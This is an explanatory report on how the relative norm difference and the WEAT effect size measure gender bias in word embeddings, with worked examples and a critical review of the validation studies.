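# Relative norm difference and WEAT effect size as measures of gender bias in word embeddings

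## What is a word embedding, and what counts as gender bias in one?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one vector, a list of numbers that a computer program learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The vectors also reflect social associations. For example, the vector for *nurse* may be closer to *she* than to *he*, and the vector for *engineer* closer to *he*. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used such differences to measure how strongly newspapers, books and web pages associate occupations and personality traits with women or men.

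Two bias scores are widely used, and both are computed from a table of word vectors and a few lists of words. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues proposed the relative norm difference, which subtracts distances, in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in the same year. Its effect size is computed from cosines, which depend only on the angles between vectors.

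### Learning vectors from text

In the 1950s, linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), illustrates the idea with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near *garlic*, *rice* and *salty*, which also appear near *spinach* and *chard*, will guess that it is a leafy green.

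Word2vec, a software package from 2013, turns this idea into a guessing task. In its most popular variant, skip-gram with negative sampling, the program goes through the text word by word and pairs each word with its real neighbours and a few random words. In the phrase *tablespoon of apricot jam*, for example, it pairs *apricot* with neighbours such as *jam* and with random words such as *aardvark*. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour, and all of them start out random. For each pair, the program computes the dot product of the first word's middle vector and the second word's neighbour vector by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A logistic function converts the dot product into a probability that the pair is real. The program then shifts the vectors slightly to raise the dot product for *apricot* and *jam*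 and lower it for *apricot* and *aardvark*. Matsui and Ferrara (2024), in *Word embedding for social sciences*, call the task a "fake" problem because its only purpose is to produce the vectors.

When two words share many neighbours, training moves their vectors toward the same neighbour vectors, and so toward each other. If a newspaper uses *nurse* in much the same contexts as *she* and *her*, the vector for *nurse* moves toward theirs, even though no one gave the program explicit information about gender.

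GloVe, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2014, counts how often each pair of words occurs close together across the whole text, then finds vectors that fit those counts. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained it on newer Wikipedia and newswire text containing 11.9 billion words and punctuation marks, counting words up to ten places apart. They obtained vectors for about 1.29 million words, in versions with 50 to 300 numbers per word.

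The program learns from the words within a set distance on either side of each word, called the window. With a wider window, a word's nearest neighbours are more often words from the same topic and less often words that could replace it. Jurafsky and Martin report that with two words on each side, the closest words to *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, were the names of other fictional schools. With five, they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*.

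### Length, cosine and distance

A vector has a length and a direction. The length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

|v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²)

Dividing every entry by this number gives a vector that points the same way but has length 1, or unit length. Length often carries information that isn't useful for studying meaning. For example, when the entries are raw neighbour counts, a word's vector is longer simply because the word occurs more often.

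There are two common ways to say how close two vectors are. The cosine is their dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin call it by far the most common measure of similarity. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference, |u − v|, which is the straight-line distance between the two points. Boyd and Syed use Euclidean distance to define closeness in their Stanford course slides, *Embeddings* (2025).

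An invented example with two numbers per word shows that the choice can matter. The vectors for *nurse*, *she* and *he* are (3, 4), (8, 6) and (5, 0), so their lengths are 5, 10 and 5.

| Pair | Cosine | Distance, original vectors | Distance, unit-length vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse* and *she* | 0.96 | 5.39 | 0.28 |
| *nurse* and *he* | 0.60 | 4.47 | 0.89 |

*Nurse* is closer to *she* by cosine but closer to *he* by distance between the original vectors, because the vector for *she* is twice as long as the other two. After rescaling to length 1, the three vectors become (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and *nurse* is closer to *she* by both measures.

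It disappears for any two vectors of unit length. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

|u − v|² = u · u − 2 (u · v) + v · v

The first and last terms are squared lengths, so both equal 1, and the dot product in the middle is now the cosine. Hence

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For *nurse* and *she* this is 2 − 1.92 = 0.08, whose square root is the 0.28 in the table. A higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so both measures rank unit-length vectors in the same order of closeness to a given unit-length vector. The sizes of the gaps still differ because of the square root. The identity requires both vectors to have length 1. Garg and colleagues rescale all their word vectors to that length, but the average of several unit-length vectors is shorter unless they all point the same way.

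### Gender words and neutral words

No single word stands for women or men, so researchers choose a list of gender words for each group, mostly in pairs such as *he* and *she*. They then choose neutral words, whose definitions do not name a gender, and check which group's words these are closer to. The lists used by Garg and colleagues are fairly typical.

| List | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
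| Words for men | 20 | he, him, father, man, boy, brother, uncle, nephew |
| Words for women | 20 | she, her, mother, woman, girl, sister, aunt, niece |
| Occupations | 76 | nurse, carpenter, librarian, physicist, housekeeper, sheriff |
| Traits with human ratings | 230 | headstrong, tactful, ambitious, gentle, logical, sentimental |
| Adjectives for intellect | 28 | inquisitive, astute, analytical, shrewd, wise |
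| Adjectives for appearance | 25 | gorgeous, plump, bald, fashionable, muscular |

The occupations come from United States census categories, shortened to single words, so chemical and electrical engineers both become *engineer*. The rated traits come from studies from 1977 and 1990 in which Williams and Best asked people how well each adjective fits women or men.

Lists of "neutral" words can include words that are gendered by definition. Garg and colleagues leave out *fireman* and *mailman*, but their rated traits include *masculine*, *feminine* and *effeminate*, and a longer adjective list includes *manly*, *maternal* and *paternal*. *Maternal* then heads their list of the adjectives closest to women in text from the 1990s, which partly reflects the word's definition. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, were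 stricter with their words for the home. They removed the Japanese for *housewife*, *husband* and *maid*, among others, and then restored them as a check. The trend over the century hardly changed, as one would expect when a handful of words joins a list of 85. The same words could distort the result more in a list of ten.

### What "bias" means here

In this literature, a word is biased toward women if its vector is closer to the words for women than to the words for men, as measured by the study's chosen score. Garg and colleagues use "bias" only in this sense. The term describes a measured association, which can have several different causes.

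The gender bias an embedding shows for an occupation could reflect who does the job, stereotypes about it, or both. If most nurses are women, an accurate newspaper will put *nurse* near *she*. Garg and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using about forty occupations, for which they had both the share of women in the job and online workers' ratings of how far people stereotypically link the job with women or men. Taken alone, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding's bias and the employment figures for 41%. When both went into one regression, the ratings still predicted the bias, but the employment figures were no longer statistically significant. This favours the stereotype explanation, though not decisively. The two predictors surely overlap, since people's picture of a typical nurse depends partly on who the nurses are, and a regression on so few occupations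 cannot separate them cleanly.

Some associations are artefacts. When Garg and colleagues compared ethnic groups by surname, *smith* came out as the occupation closest to white Americans because Smith is a common surname among them. *Conductor* can mean someone who works on trains or someone who leads an orchestra, so its vector mixes the two. They dropped both words from their regressions. Gender scores have the same problem because the study converts all words to lower case, so *mason* the trade shares a vector with Mason the man's name. Associations can also vary by chance. Word2vec starts from random vectors and samples random words during training, so two runs on the same text can give different results. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise researchers to train several embeddings on resampled documents and average them.

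A bias score from a corpus of books describes the associations in what their authors wrote, which may differ from what the public thought. Sakai and colleagues built their embeddings from Japanese books and estimate that men made up between 66% and 92% of the authors, depending on the year.

Jurafsky and Martin tie harm to what a system does, such as ranking job applicants unfairly or demeaning a group. A gender association in an embedding is therefore not harmful in itself. For example, a historian can find a strong association in novels from 1910 without harming anyone.

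### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Mouse* has the same vector whether the text is about rodents or computers. Later language models such as BERT use the surrounding sentence to compute a new vector each time a word occurs, so they can distinguish the two senses.

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested whether a model with context-dependent vectors drops a stereotype when the sentence contradicts it. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch, found the boundary that best separates its vectors for female and male words, and checked on which side a profession falls in sentences such as the Dutch for "She is a plumber". The profession landed on the correct side far more often when the sentence matched the stereotype than when it went against it, and generic job titles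 tended to land on the male side even when the sentence was plainly about a woman. The test covers only one model and short artificial sentences, but it suggests that context-dependent vectors can carry gender defaults much like those in a fixed table of vectors.

But measuring those defaults takes more decisions. The relative norm difference and the WEAT effect size, as originally defined, need one vector per word. With a context-dependent model, the researcher must first choose which sentences to feed in and which of the model's layers to read, and Plisiecki (2026) points out in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that there is no settled justification for picking one layer over another. These contextual vectors also mix meaning with grammar, punctuation and capital letters. Plisiecki grants that fixed vectors are no longer the dominant kind and that they blur the senses of a word, but considers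 them an unusually good default choice for scientific measurement because a researcher can average them, draw a direction through them and look up a word's nearest neighbours to see what a score reflects.

That is largely why they are still used in 2025 and 2026. Carlson and colleagues, whose new GloVe vectors include words such as *covid* that the 2014 set lacked, also mention uses in languages with little text and in programs that must run with little computing power. But most people who use fixed vectors to study bias are social scientists with a historical or national body of text. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists applications such as studies of stereotypes about social groups over two centuries, studies of xenophobia in old travel writing, and comparisons across dozens of languages. Outside gender research, *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting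 Diachronic Language Change* compares the word associations of younger and older adults with embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century.

In the Japanese study, Sakai and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each year from 1900 to 1999, using a national library dataset of yearly counts for sequences of up to five words. They scored each word in each year by subtracting its average cosine with words for men from its average cosine with words for women. Words for the home stayed close to words for women throughout. Words for work and politics moved away from words for women before 1945 and toward them afterwards, but remained closer to words for men overall. Across 18 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.364 with women's share of the jobs, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

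Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Increasingly separate spheres?*, did something similar with 125,532 articles published from 1990 to 2023 in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. For each word, they averaged a fixed vector from word2vec with one from fastText, a related method that also learns from parts of words. This suits Chinese, where many words combine characters that have their own meanings. From the late 1990s, the newspaper's language increasingly separated women from public roles, while the link between women and domestic roles stayed strong. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* applies WEAT and a second bias measure to occupations in Arabic media and online text, in a region where women hold 11% of managerial posts, compared with a world average of 27.1%.

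## How is the relative norm difference computed, and what was it checked against?

The relative norm difference (RND) is the difference between a neutral word's distance from the average vector for men and its distance from the average vector for women. Garg and colleagues compared it with census figures, people's ratings of jobs and surveys about personality traits. They then used it to track stereotypes across nine decades of American text.

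### The calculation

The researcher starts with a list A of words for men, a list B of words for women and a list of neutral words.

1. Rescale every word vector to length 1.
2. Average the vectors of list A to get the group vector v_A, and those of list B to get v_B.
3. For each neutral word w, measure the Euclidean distance to v_A and to v_B.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first.
5. Add up or average the results over the list of neutral words.

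For a single word, the score is

RND(w) = |w − v_A| − |w − v_B|

A positive score means that the word is farther from the words for men, and so closer to the words for women.

In an invented example, both group vectors have a squared length of 0.48. They are shorter than 1 because the words in each list point in somewhat different directions. With 20 words per list, 0.48 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.45 between different words in the same list. The neutral words still have length 1, so the squared distance from a neutral word to v_A is

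|w − v_A|² = 1 + 0.48 − 2 (w · v_A)

and the same formula holds for v_B.

| Word | w · v_A | w · v_B | Distance to v_A | Distance to v_B | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | 0.15 | 0.25 | √1.18 = 1.0863 | √0.98 = 0.9899 | +0.096 |
| *engineer* | 0.22 | 0.14 | √1.04 = 1.0198 | √1.20 = 1.0954 | −0.076 |

*Nurse* is closer to women and *engineer* to men. Their scores nearly cancel, so the average for the two-word list is +0.010, which looks almost neutral. A list average near zero can hide strong associations in both directions, so it helps to look at the individual words too.

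Scores of this size are normal. By the triangle inequality, no word can score more than the distance between v_A and v_B, which is usually modest because words like *he* and *she* appear in very similar contexts.

### Sum or average, difference or distance

Garg and colleagues describe the score in two ways in their 2018 *PNAS* article. In the overview, it is the average distance over the neutral words, called the relative norm difference. In the methods section, the equation is a sum, called the relative norm distance. The two are the same for a single word, and for a fixed list they differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect correlations. But sums over lists of different lengths aren't comparable, because a list of 50 words would have twice the total of a list of 25 words with the same average bias.

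The overview also gets the sign wrong, so code written from it alone will reverse the sign of every score. It subtracts the distance for men from the distance for women, which makes a negative result mean closer to women, but it describes a negative result as closer to men. The equation and the charts agree if men are the first group, and this report follows their convention.

A third ambiguity concerns the gender words. The overview first describes the average distance to individual words such as *she* and *female*, and then the distance to their average vector, or group vector. These quantities are different, since the distance to an average is never larger than the average distance. The equation uses the group vectors.

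The definition doesn't include a significance test, but *Relative Norm Distance (RND) analysis*, a function in the R package PsychWordVec, adds one for a single list of neutral words. It rearranges the data up to 10,000 times and reports how often this produces a larger difference than the real data. By default it counts differences in both directions, which is more cautious than a one-sided test.

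### Employment and stereotypes

Garg and colleagues first tested whether the score reflects anything outside the text by comparing it with women's share of each occupation in the United States in 2015. They computed the score from word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. In the 2017 preprint, they converted the share p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when women hold half the jobs. Across 66 occupations, the r-squared between the score and the log odds was 0.46, meaning that a straight-line fit on one accounts for 46% of the variation in the other.

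The published article replaces the log odds with a simpler figure, the percentage of women minus the percentage of men. The results are similar for most checks.

| Check | r-squared, preprint | r-squared, published article |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, all occupations, Google News | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Employment, professional occupations only | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Stereotype ratings, smaller set of occupations | 0.66 | 0.66 |
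| Employment, the same smaller set | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Employment, separate embedding for each decade | 0.11 to 0.30 | at least 0.12 |

The choice of embedding matters much more. When Garg and colleagues repeated the employment check in the preprint with two sets of GloVe vectors, the r-squared fell to 0.127 for vectors from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and to 0.085 for vectors from Wikipedia and newswire text. Both results are statistically significant, but the second leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. Google News is therefore a favourable case. The comparison changes both the text and the training method, so we can't tell which weakened the fit.

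The same score can also correspond to different employment figures in different embeddings, so a researcher can't use the line fitted to one embedding to convert another's scores into percentages. On the preprint's fitted line for Google News, a score of −0.05 corresponds to a workforce that is about 26% women. For the historical embeddings, the coefficients give about 15%, while the preprint's text gives about 12%.

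In the preprint's regression on both employment and stereotype ratings, only the ratings stayed significant. The published article leaves this regression out of its main text and compares residuals instead. Garg and colleagues used employment to predict each occupation's RND and, separately, its stereotype rating, then correlated the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. The correlation was 0.811, up from 0.65 in the preprint. So when a job's vector is closer to women than employment predicts, people also tend to rate the job as more feminine than employment predicts. This is good evidence that RND reflects more than employment.

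Some of the individual errors fit that account. *Nurse*, *housekeeper* and *librarian* were closer to women than employment predicted, and *mechanic*, *carpenter* and *janitor* were closer to men. But *secretary* was closer to men than predicted, perhaps because news articles often mention cabinet secretaries, and *sailor* and *judge* were closer to women.

Garg and colleagues found that using cosines instead of distances barely changed their results, so the census and the ratings support a score based on cosine about as well as one based on distance.

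Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, compared RND with two other scores. One was axis projection, which measures how far a word's vector extends along the line from the men's group vector to the women's. The other divides the word's distances to those two vectors instead of subtracting them. The researchers trained a separate embedding on 2018 tweets from each of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., averaged each score over themed word lists, and correlated the averages with official statistics.

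| Theme of the words | Statistic for each region | RND | Axis projection | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Women's pay relative to men's | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Crime | Women's share of state legislators | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Science and technology | Women's share of maths and computing degrees | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The figures are r-squared values, and the relationship is negative in the first two rows. For example, women earned less relative to men in states where words such as *dangerous* and *toxic* were closer to women. RND fitted slightly worse than axis projection every time. All the values are probably too high, because Friedman and colleagues selected the best-fitting words from each list using the same regions on which they measured the fit. They also present only three of the 45 combinations of themes and statistics they examined for the US. The results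 show that RND can pick up regional differences in a very different kind of text, but they are weak evidence for ranking the scores.

### Nine decades of American text

For their historical analysis, Garg and colleagues used nine existing embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The text came from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English, a collection with a similar mix of genres in each decade. In every decade, occupations with more women scored closer to women. The fit was best in the 1920s, with an r-squared of 0.30 in the preprint, and worst in the 1990s, at 0.11.

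The choice of training method made little difference here. Across 623 occupation-decade pairs pooled from all decades, r-squared was 0.235. It was 0.266 with vectors from singular value decomposition, which compresses a large table of word counts.

Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in every decade. If it did not, a rising score could mean only that the scale had changed. As evidence, they compare one regression for all decades with a regression that also includes a term for each decade. In the published article, the extra terms raise the r-squared only from 0.236 to 0.298.

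In the preprint's results for the 1910s, an increase of 0.01 in the score went with an increase of 0.47 in the log odds that a worker was a woman. By the 1990s, that figure had fallen to 0.22. The difference between these slopes is roughly twice its standard error, so chance could explain it, though not easily. The historical scores are better for showing the direction of a trend than for estimating the number of women in a job.

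On average, occupation words were closer to men than to women in every decade, and the score moved steadily toward zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of the jobs rose. The two lines in the published chart run close together partly because Garg and colleagues used their regression to align the two vertical scales.

The published article also reports that occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the vector for men in every decade. The preprint, which used log odds, had described the fitted lines as passing approximately through zero. The offset could reflect a habit of writing about workers as men, or it could come from a difference in length between the two group vectors, which shifts all scores in the same direction.

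The lists of the most strongly gendered occupations contain both expected results and noise. *Nurse* was the occupation closest to women in all nine decades, and *architect* was among the ten closest to men in all nine. But *dentist* was among the ten closest to women in seven decades, although most American dentists were men throughout the century. *Mechanic* was also among the ten closest to women in the 1920s. Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word.

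### Personality traits

No census covers personality traits, so Garg and colleagues checked the adjective scores against the surveys by Williams and Best. They compared the 1977 ratings of 230 adjectives with scores from the 1970s embedding, and the 1990 ratings with scores from the 1990s embedding. Both correlations were highly significant but weak. The published article gives an r-squared of at least 0.095, so the ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores in the decade with the weaker fit. The word list includes *masculine* and *feminine*, which improve the fit without testing any stereotype. The scores may be useful for averages over many traits, but these correlations are weak support for conclusions about one trait.

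In the best-known historical finding, words for competence, such as *intelligent*, *logical* and *thoughtful*, moved toward women by 0.005 per decade from 1960 to 1990 (p = 0.0036). Garg and colleagues calculate that at this rate the words would be equally close to women and men shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance, such as *attractive* and *ugly*, showed no significant trend. Garg and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the two trends differ, and finding that only one is significant does not establish that they do.

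The projected date also assumes that a score of zero is neutral. In the 1990s embedding, traits that people had rated as neutral scored between −0.024 and −0.029. The projection implies that the competence words averaged about −0.016 in 1990, which already put them on the women's side of those neutral traits. The movement toward women may well be real, but the year in which it reaches equality depends on which score is treated as neutral.

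A slope of 0.005 is also hard to judge without knowing how much any list of words drifts between separately trained embeddings. Jones et al. (2019) built a baseline for this drift from the same family of historical embeddings. They formed "concepts" from randomly chosen words, measured how the association between pairs of concepts changed over the decades, and fitted a line to each pair's results. The slopes from many random pairs show how large a trend must be to stand out from ordinary variation.

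To look for a change across adjectives in general, Garg and colleagues took the scores of a much longer list of adjectives and correlated each decade with every other decade. The 1910s to 1960s resembled one another, as did the 1970s to 1990s. The sharpest change between neighbouring decades was from the 1960s to the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, which Garg and colleagues suggest as the cause.

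One alternative explanation is that the group vectors became more or less reliable as the amount of text grew. Garg and colleagues found that variation among the words within each group changed little over the century, which makes this less likely. The timing alone still can't separate the women's movement from other changes in what Americans wrote and published in those years.

*Hysterical* was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990, while *emotional* moved closer to women. In the Google News vectors, however, *hysterical* is closer to women than *emotional* is, so its apparent decline may be specific to the historical collection.

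### Feminine and masculine traits over time

Garg and colleagues assembled their competence and appearance words from websites. Bhatia and Bhatia (2021), in *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time*, repeated the historical analysis with traits that psychologists already used to study gender. They registered their plan in advance and kept the same gender words and distance measure. However, they reversed the subtraction, so a positive score in their paper means that a trait is closer to men. The results below follow the convention from the start of this section, where positive means closer to women.

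The traits came from three sources. The Bem Sex Role Inventory (1974) is a questionnaire in which people rate themselves on traits considered masculine, such as *assertive*, or feminine, such as *gentle*. The Personal Attributes Questionnaire (1978) has a similar purpose. Cejka and Eagly compiled the third set in 1999 to study how people picture occupations, and divided it into personality, thinking and physical appearance. Bhatia and Bhatia scored each trait in each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Their regressions let each trait have its own typical score, so that a few unusual words would not dominate the result.

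| Source of the traits | Feminine traits, change per decade | Masculine traits, change per decade | p-value for narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bem Sex Role Inventory | −0.007 | −0.002 | < 0.001 |
| Personal Attributes Questionnaire | −0.005 | −0.001 | 0.044 |
| Cejka and Eagly | −0.003 | −0.001 | 0.135 |

As expected, feminine traits were closer to women than masculine traits were on all three lists. Over the century, feminine traits moved significantly toward men, but masculine traits did not move significantly. Bhatia and Bhatia had predicted that both would change, because women had entered many jobs that used to be mostly male.

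The evidence that the gap between masculine and feminine traits narrowed is less consistent. To correct for running three tests, Bhatia and Bhatia required a p-value below 0.017, which only the Bem list met. The lists are also short. The Personal Attributes Questionnaire contributed six masculine and six feminine words, and Cejka and Eagly had only two masculine traits for thinking, *analytical* and *mathematical*. The Bem list includes the words *masculine* and *feminine*. The gap for physical traits such as *muscular* and *pretty* persisted throughout the century.

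The stability of masculine traits does not contradict the movement of competence words toward women, because the two results concern different words and different periods. *Assertive*, *dominant* and *aggressive* do not describe intelligence, and Garg and colleagues measured their trend only from 1960.

Bhatia and Bhatia defend subtracting one distance from the other because language can change in ways unrelated to gender. If writers start using a trait word more often for objects than for people, the word moves away from the words for men. A researcher who looked only at that distance might conclude that the trait had become less masculine. But the word probably moves away from the words for women too, so the subtraction removes most of the shared change.

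But subtraction also hides which distance changed. When Bhatia and Bhatia looked at the distances separately, they found a different pattern for each list of feminine traits. The Bem traits moved away from the words for women, though the change was not quite significant, and stayed about as far from the words for men. The traits from the Personal Attributes Questionnaire moved closer to both groups of words, but more to those for men. Cejka and Eagly's traits moved away from both, but more from those for women. The relative score fell in all three cases. Bhatia and Bhatia write that they do not know how to interpret these differences and suspect that some reflect purely linguistic change. A fall in RND shows that a trait became less closely tied to women relative to men, but not whether writers stopped using it for women or started using it for men.

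## How is the WEAT effect size computed, and what does it test?

The WEAT effect size is the difference between two word lists' average association with gender, divided by the standard deviation of that association across all the words in both lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychology experiment from 1998. In the IAT, people sort words as fast as they can while two concepts, such as flowers and pleasant words, share a response. They respond faster when the paired concepts seem similar, and the difference in response times measures how strongly they associate the two.

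WEAT uses cosines between word vectors in place of response times.

### The association score

The test needs four lists of words. X and Y are the target words, such as technical jobs and caring jobs, and must have the same length. A and B are the attribute words, such as words for men and words for women. The association score of a word w is

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

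When A is the list of words for men, a positive score means a closer association with men, which is the reverse of the sign convention for RND. Here is an invented example with two words per list.

| | *he* | *man* | *she* | *woman* | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *engineer* (X) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 − 0.18 = +0.08 |
| *mechanic* (X) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 − 0.17 = +0.10 |
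| *nurse* (Y) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 − 0.27 = −0.10 |
| *librarian* (Y) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.18 − 0.26 = −0.08 |

When all word vectors have unit length, no association score can exceed the distance between the two group vectors, v_A and v_B. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* and conclude that researchers can't compare raw scores across embeddings, because the maximum differs. They report distances between the group vectors from 0.198 to 5.206 in ten language models. Averages of unit-length vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the highest figure must come from vectors of other lengths, and the range probably reflects vector length as well as gender.

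### From association scores to an effect size

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. In the example it is 0.18 − (−0.18) = 0.36. The effect size uses means and divides by a standard deviation:

d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / (standard deviation of the scores over X and Y together)

The numerator is 0.09 − (−0.09) = 0.18. The four scores average zero and their squares add up to 0.0328. Dividing that sum by 4 and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.0906, so d = 1.99. Dividing by 3 instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.1046, so d = 1.72.

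The published formula doesn't specify whether to use the sample or population standard deviation. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues used the sample version in their calculations. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) also defines d that way, while Schröder and colleagues use the population version. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) report an effect size of about 1.93 for a four-word example. Their scores give 1.92 with the population version but 1.66 with the sample version. With eight words per list, a common length, the two versions differ by only about 3%.

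A positive d means that the words in X are closer to men than the words in Y are, but the words in Y may also be closer to men than to women. If all four scores in the example were 0.20 higher, every job would be closer to men than to women, and d would still be 1.72. It would also be 1.72 if all four scores were ten times smaller.

### The permutation test

To get a p-value, the researcher pools the words in X and Y, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way (only six ways if there are four words in total), and computes the test statistic for each split.

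| First list | Second list | Test statistic | d (sample version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *engineer*, *mechanic* | *nurse*, *librarian* | +0.36 | 1.72 |
| *mechanic*, *librarian* | *engineer*, *nurse* | +0.04 | 0.19 |
| *engineer*, *librarian* | *mechanic*, *nurse* | 0 | 0 |
| *mechanic*, *nurse* | *engineer*, *librarian* | 0 | 0 |
| *engineer*, *nurse* | *mechanic*, *librarian* | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| *nurse*, *librarian* | *engineer*, *mechanic* | −0.36 | −1.72 |

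Caliskan and colleagues define the p-value as the share of splits whose statistic is strictly greater than that of the real split. No split exceeds 0.36, so this definition gives p = 0, an absurd result for four words. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* also counts ties. The real split always ties with itself, so p becomes 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the smallest p-value four words can give, however strong the bias. The minimum falls to 1/20 with three words per list, 1/70 with four and 1/12,870 with eight.

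Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value from the curve's tail, instead of counting splits. For the four jobs, that method gives a p-value of about 0.043, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the exact p-value is 0.17. The approximation is much better for longer lists.

The normal curve also makes the p-value depend only on d and the length of the lists. With m words in each list, the standard deviation of the test statistic over all splits is √(2m) times the sample standard deviation of the scores. The real statistic is m × d times that same standard deviation. Dividing one by the other shows how far the real result lies from the centre of the curve:

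z = d × √(m/2)

With eight words per list, z is twice d. Caliskan and colleagues' comparison of mathematics and arts words has d = 1.06, so z = 2.12 and p is about 0.017, close to the 0.018 they report. A p-value computed this way depends only on d and the number of words, so it adds no information to them.

The null hypothesis is that X and Y don't differ in their relative similarity to A and B. Caliskan and colleagues describe shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the target words and leaves A and B fixed. The test therefore doesn't show whether other words for men and women, or another embedding trained on the same text, would give the same result.

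Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that the test treats each association score as one exact observation, even though it is an average of many cosines. They simulated data with no built-in bias and obtained similar results, so they argue that the method gives false confidence. They propose instead a Bayesian model of the individual cosines, which produced fairly wide intervals for the associations.

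The permutation test also assumes that the words are interchangeable if there is no bias. Real lists often violate this assumption. *Algebra*, *geometry* and *calculus* have similar vectors, so they tend to score alike on any comparison, even one that doesn't involve gender. Replacing A and B with pairs of lists unrelated to gender would show how often the mathematics and arts words separate anyway.

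### Three tests of gender stereotypes

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier IAT studies and applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They repeated it with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Each list in their gender tests has eight words.

| X and Y | A and B | d, GloVe | p, GloVe | d, word2vec | p, word2vec | Effect size in the human IAT |
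|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's names | Career and family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 1.89 | 0.0001 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics and arts | Words for men and women | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 | 0.027 | 0.82 |
| Science and arts | Words for men and women | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

All three results match the stereotype. Men's names are more strongly associated than women's names with words such as *salary* and *office*, and less strongly with words such as *wedding* and *home*. The results are also stable across the two embeddings, but in another of the paper's tests, the association between young people's names and pleasant words fell from 1.21 in GloVe to −0.08 in word2vec, perhaps because some of the names are rare in the news.

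The science word list includes *Einstein* and *NASA*, and the arts list includes *Shakespeare*. A famous man's surname may be close to *he* and *his* because writers use those pronouns for him, so its closeness is weak evidence that physics or poetry is associated with men. With eight words in a list, one such name can noticeably change the effect size.

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing d directly with human effect sizes because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. An embedding combines the writing of many people, so there is no variation between individuals to measure. The career test has the largest effect in the embedding but the smallest in people.

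The usual labels for effect sizes (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) do not carry over to WEAT. When sixteen words are split at random into two lists of eight, the effect size d has a standard deviation of 0.5. Chance alone therefore often produces a "medium" effect, and about one random split in nine produces a "large" one in either direction.

### Why d cannot exceed 2

Let D be the difference between the mean scores of X and Y. The lists have equal length, so the overall mean lies halfway between the two list means, at a distance of D/2 from each. The population variance of all the scores is then

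variance = (average variance within the two lists) + (D/2)²

The variance within the lists can't be negative, so the standard deviation is at least |D|/2, and dividing D by it gives a number between −2 and 2. In the four-job example, the variance within the lists is only 0.0001, compared with 0.0081 for (D/2)², so d is close to the limit.

Using the sample standard deviation lowers the limit slightly, to 1.73 for four words in total and 1.94 for sixteen. The career result of 1.81 is therefore near the maximum, and a stronger stereotype could increase d only a little.

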